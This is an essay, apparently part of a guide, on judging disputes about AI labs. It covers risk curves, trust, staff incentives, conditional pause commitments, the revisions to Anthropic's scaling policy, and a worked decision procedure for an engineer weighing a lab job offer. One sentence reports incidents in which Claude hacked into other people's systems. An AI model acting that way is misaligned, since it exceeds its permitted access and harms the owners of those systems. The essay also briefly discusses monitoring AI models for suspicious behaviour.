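Some disagreements that sound moral are partly factual. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain". Critics who consider small improvements worthless may seem to have stricter morals, but Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he also rejects their belief that only dramatically better safety measures can prevent disaster.

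We can draw that picture as an S-shaped curve, where *x* is the amount of safety effort and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). At *x* = 0, one more unit of effort raises the chance from 50% to 73%. At *x* = −6, the same unit raises it from 0.2% to 0.7%. Two people with the same morals will therefore value a lab's modest improvements very differently if they disagree about where on the curve we are.

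Consent is harder to turn into a question of fact. Someone who shares Carlsmith's view that no private company should impose such a risk might still accept it from an elected government or under a treaty. It helps to ask critics whose approval, if anyone's, would be enough, because one may want a law while another would object to superintelligence even if most voters approved.

Another question is whether a person may join a harmful enterprise to improve it. Bilal Chughtai, whose resignation from Google DeepMind became public in September, considered this before he joined a lab. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, he thought it reasonable to feel bad about working for a company that builds such a dangerous technology, even in a safety role and whatever the consequences. Someone who feels strongly enough about this can decline the job without winning an argument about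 its effects, and need not conclude that a colleague who accepts is wrong about the facts.

### Whom to trust

People who trust a company will accept promises from it that others dismiss. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists reasons to doubt the company, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, the abandoned commitment to pause, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where Claude hacked into other people's systems. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks it had little choice in several cases.

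Both lists can be accurate, so adding items to them is unlikely to settle the dispute. Asking what an untrustworthy company would have done in the same situation helps more. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy company would keep a certain promise 90% of the time. If an untrustworthy one would keep it 80% of the time because doing so requires little sacrifice, seeing the company keep it should raise your estimate only to 53%. If an untrustworthy one would keep it only 20% of the time, your estimate should rise to 82%.

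Two people can therefore choose a promise that a company will find hard to keep, and each write down how likely they think the company is to keep it. They might ask whether Anthropic will still observe its 14-day wait a year from now if a rival has overtaken it.

### Salary, shares and friends

Chughtai warned that shares given to employees in stages can keep them at a lab longer than they would like. He worried most about people who decide whether to release a model, and less about companies whose shares are easy to sell. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its shares fell below their initial price of $83, then recovered to almost $99 by 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Employees may find it easier to sell their shares and leave, but they can also now see every day how much they gain from good news for the company.

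A lab can also influence what its staff say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Chughtai expected that a lab employee who admired a group campaigning for a pause would find it hard to say so publicly.

Critics of labs face pressures of their own. A researcher whose friends and donors all consider the labs reckless could lose both by joining a lab. These pressures are a reason to give less weight to a person's unsupported opinion, but they don't weaken that person's arguments.

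### Agreeing on what would trigger a pause

People who disagree about a lab can sometimes agree on a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a stated way if a stated event or test result occurs. One example is the defender and the critic whose double crux was whether repairs to AI monitoring would keep working on new models. Although they expect different results, they can agree today that the lab should continue if the repairs work and pause if the repairs fail.

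A double crux makes a good trigger for this reason. The agreement still has to specify the test, who will run it, how long the pause will last and what happens if the result is unclear. A critic who thinks training the next model is already unacceptable will not sign, because the lab would keep training until the result came in.

### How the labs' promises have worked out

Karnofsky helped METR develop this idea for AI companies in 2023. METR's proposal allowed a developer to continue past its limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks, but the developer had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

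Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk from a new model was low, so it activated the next level of protection, which included filters to block dangerous requests. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made these safeguards so hard to evade without the policy, because the work needed help from busy people in many departments. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

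The same release broke an earlier promise. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define each safety level, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the warning tests for the next level were missing. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

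The higher levels would have been far harder to meet. They implied protecting models from theft by government hackers, which Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to declare its models below the threshold, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

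The present policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic meets the one for AI-accelerated research if it observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filing for investors. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models.

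It makes sense to let expectations count, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time test scores show it. But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't include the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects.

Meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. The policy calls for Anthropic to record all critical development work, use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and improve its security and alignment testing. The company said it was still evaluating the implications. According to Karnofsky, crossing the highest research threshold in the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown.

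Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a simpler kind of conditional commitment. The wait starts when the company finishes training the model, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous test of danger. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. That is a serious weakness when the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities. METR's staff inside the company might check how it applies the exemption, if their access allows it.

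### Are the tests too vague to bind anyone?

A company that stands to lose billions of dollars from a pause has a strong reason to interpret an unclear test in its own favour, and the employees who interpret it may own shares. Tests for biological risk are one example of how unclear the results can be. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models exist.

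The same problem affects promises with no test at all, such as Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic decides AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would decide this. Anthropic also says it will extend its six-week training delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory, but it alone decides what is satisfactory.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended vague promises as first drafts. He argued that research good enough to support precise promises could take decades, so companies should try something, notice what goes wrong and improve it. He suggested that critics pay more attention to how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. He has since added that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong safeguard, and that a promise a company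 is able to break can still work, because companies want to avoid the embarrassment of falling short.

The record supports him on safeguards that a company can afford, but it gives much less reason to expect a company to stop because it promised to. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it promised to pause if necessary and $380 billion when it withdrew the promise, but does not claim that the money caused the change. In 2025, Anthropic treated an unclear result as a reason for caution, which required some filters and a lot of staff time. At the higher levels, the same rule could have delayed it by years.

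Being able to revise a policy helps the company learn, but it harms people who relied on the old version. Mowshowitz writes that many people relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions. Someone considering a job there should not depend on the company's promise to stop, but they can make a conditional commitment about their own work.

### A procedure for a newcomer

Suppose the engineer has until the end of the month to accept the lab's offer. She hears from two people who know far more than she does. A member of the lab's safety team tells her the work is urgent, and a researcher who left the industry tells her nobody should do it.

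She begins by writing down her verdict, which is a 60% chance that taking the job would do more good than harm. She then lists the three beliefs it depends on: the lab will keep her team's findings out of the training of stronger models, her arrival won't draw other engineers into capabilities research, and the work requires models she can't study elsewhere. She checks that she would refuse the job if any of these proved false.

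The engineer then asks both experts what would change their minds. The team member says he would leave if managers used the team's findings in training over the team's objections. The critic says she would drop her objection to this particular job if the lab let an outsider confirm that this never happens. Whether managers do this matters to both experts, and the engineer can ask former members of the team about it. If the critic had said that no evidence could change her mind because joining is wrong in itself, the engineer would have to decide whether she agrees.

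Next she looks for steps that make sense whichever expert is right. She asks the lab to put in writing its policy on her team's findings, and checks whether her contract would stop her from criticising the company after she leaves. She also asks the university whether it would hold her other offer for a year. These requests are easy to make, and she would learn something from a refusal.

If the university agrees, she has three choices. She gives each a rough score for how much good it would do, with negative scores for harm.

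| Choice | If the team member is right | If the critic is right | Average at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job with no plan to leave | 10 | −10 | 2.0 |
| Take it for a year, and leave if her conditions fail | 8 | −3 | 3.6 |
| Take the university post now | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |

The one-year trial has the best average, but the university post is the only choice that does some good in both cases. If she is unwilling to risk doing harm, she should take the university post. Otherwise, she should try the job for a year.

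The trial's advantage depends on her leaving if the conditions fail. Suppose she thinks there is only an even chance she would leave, because by then she will have colleagues she likes and shares she has not yet received. Her score if the critic is right then falls from −3 to −6.5, halfway to −10, and the average falls to 2.2, no better than the university post. So she plans to live on what the university would have paid her, and gives her friend a signed note of the conditions under which she will resign.

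Finally, she sets a date to review the decision. A good time is just after she receives a batch of shares, when leaving costs her least. She should review it sooner if one of her conditions fails. At the review, she writes down her verdict and reasons afresh before her friend returns the original note. If she has become much more comfortable with the lab but cannot name anything she learned that explains it, she should suspect that working there has changed her mind without giving her better evidence.
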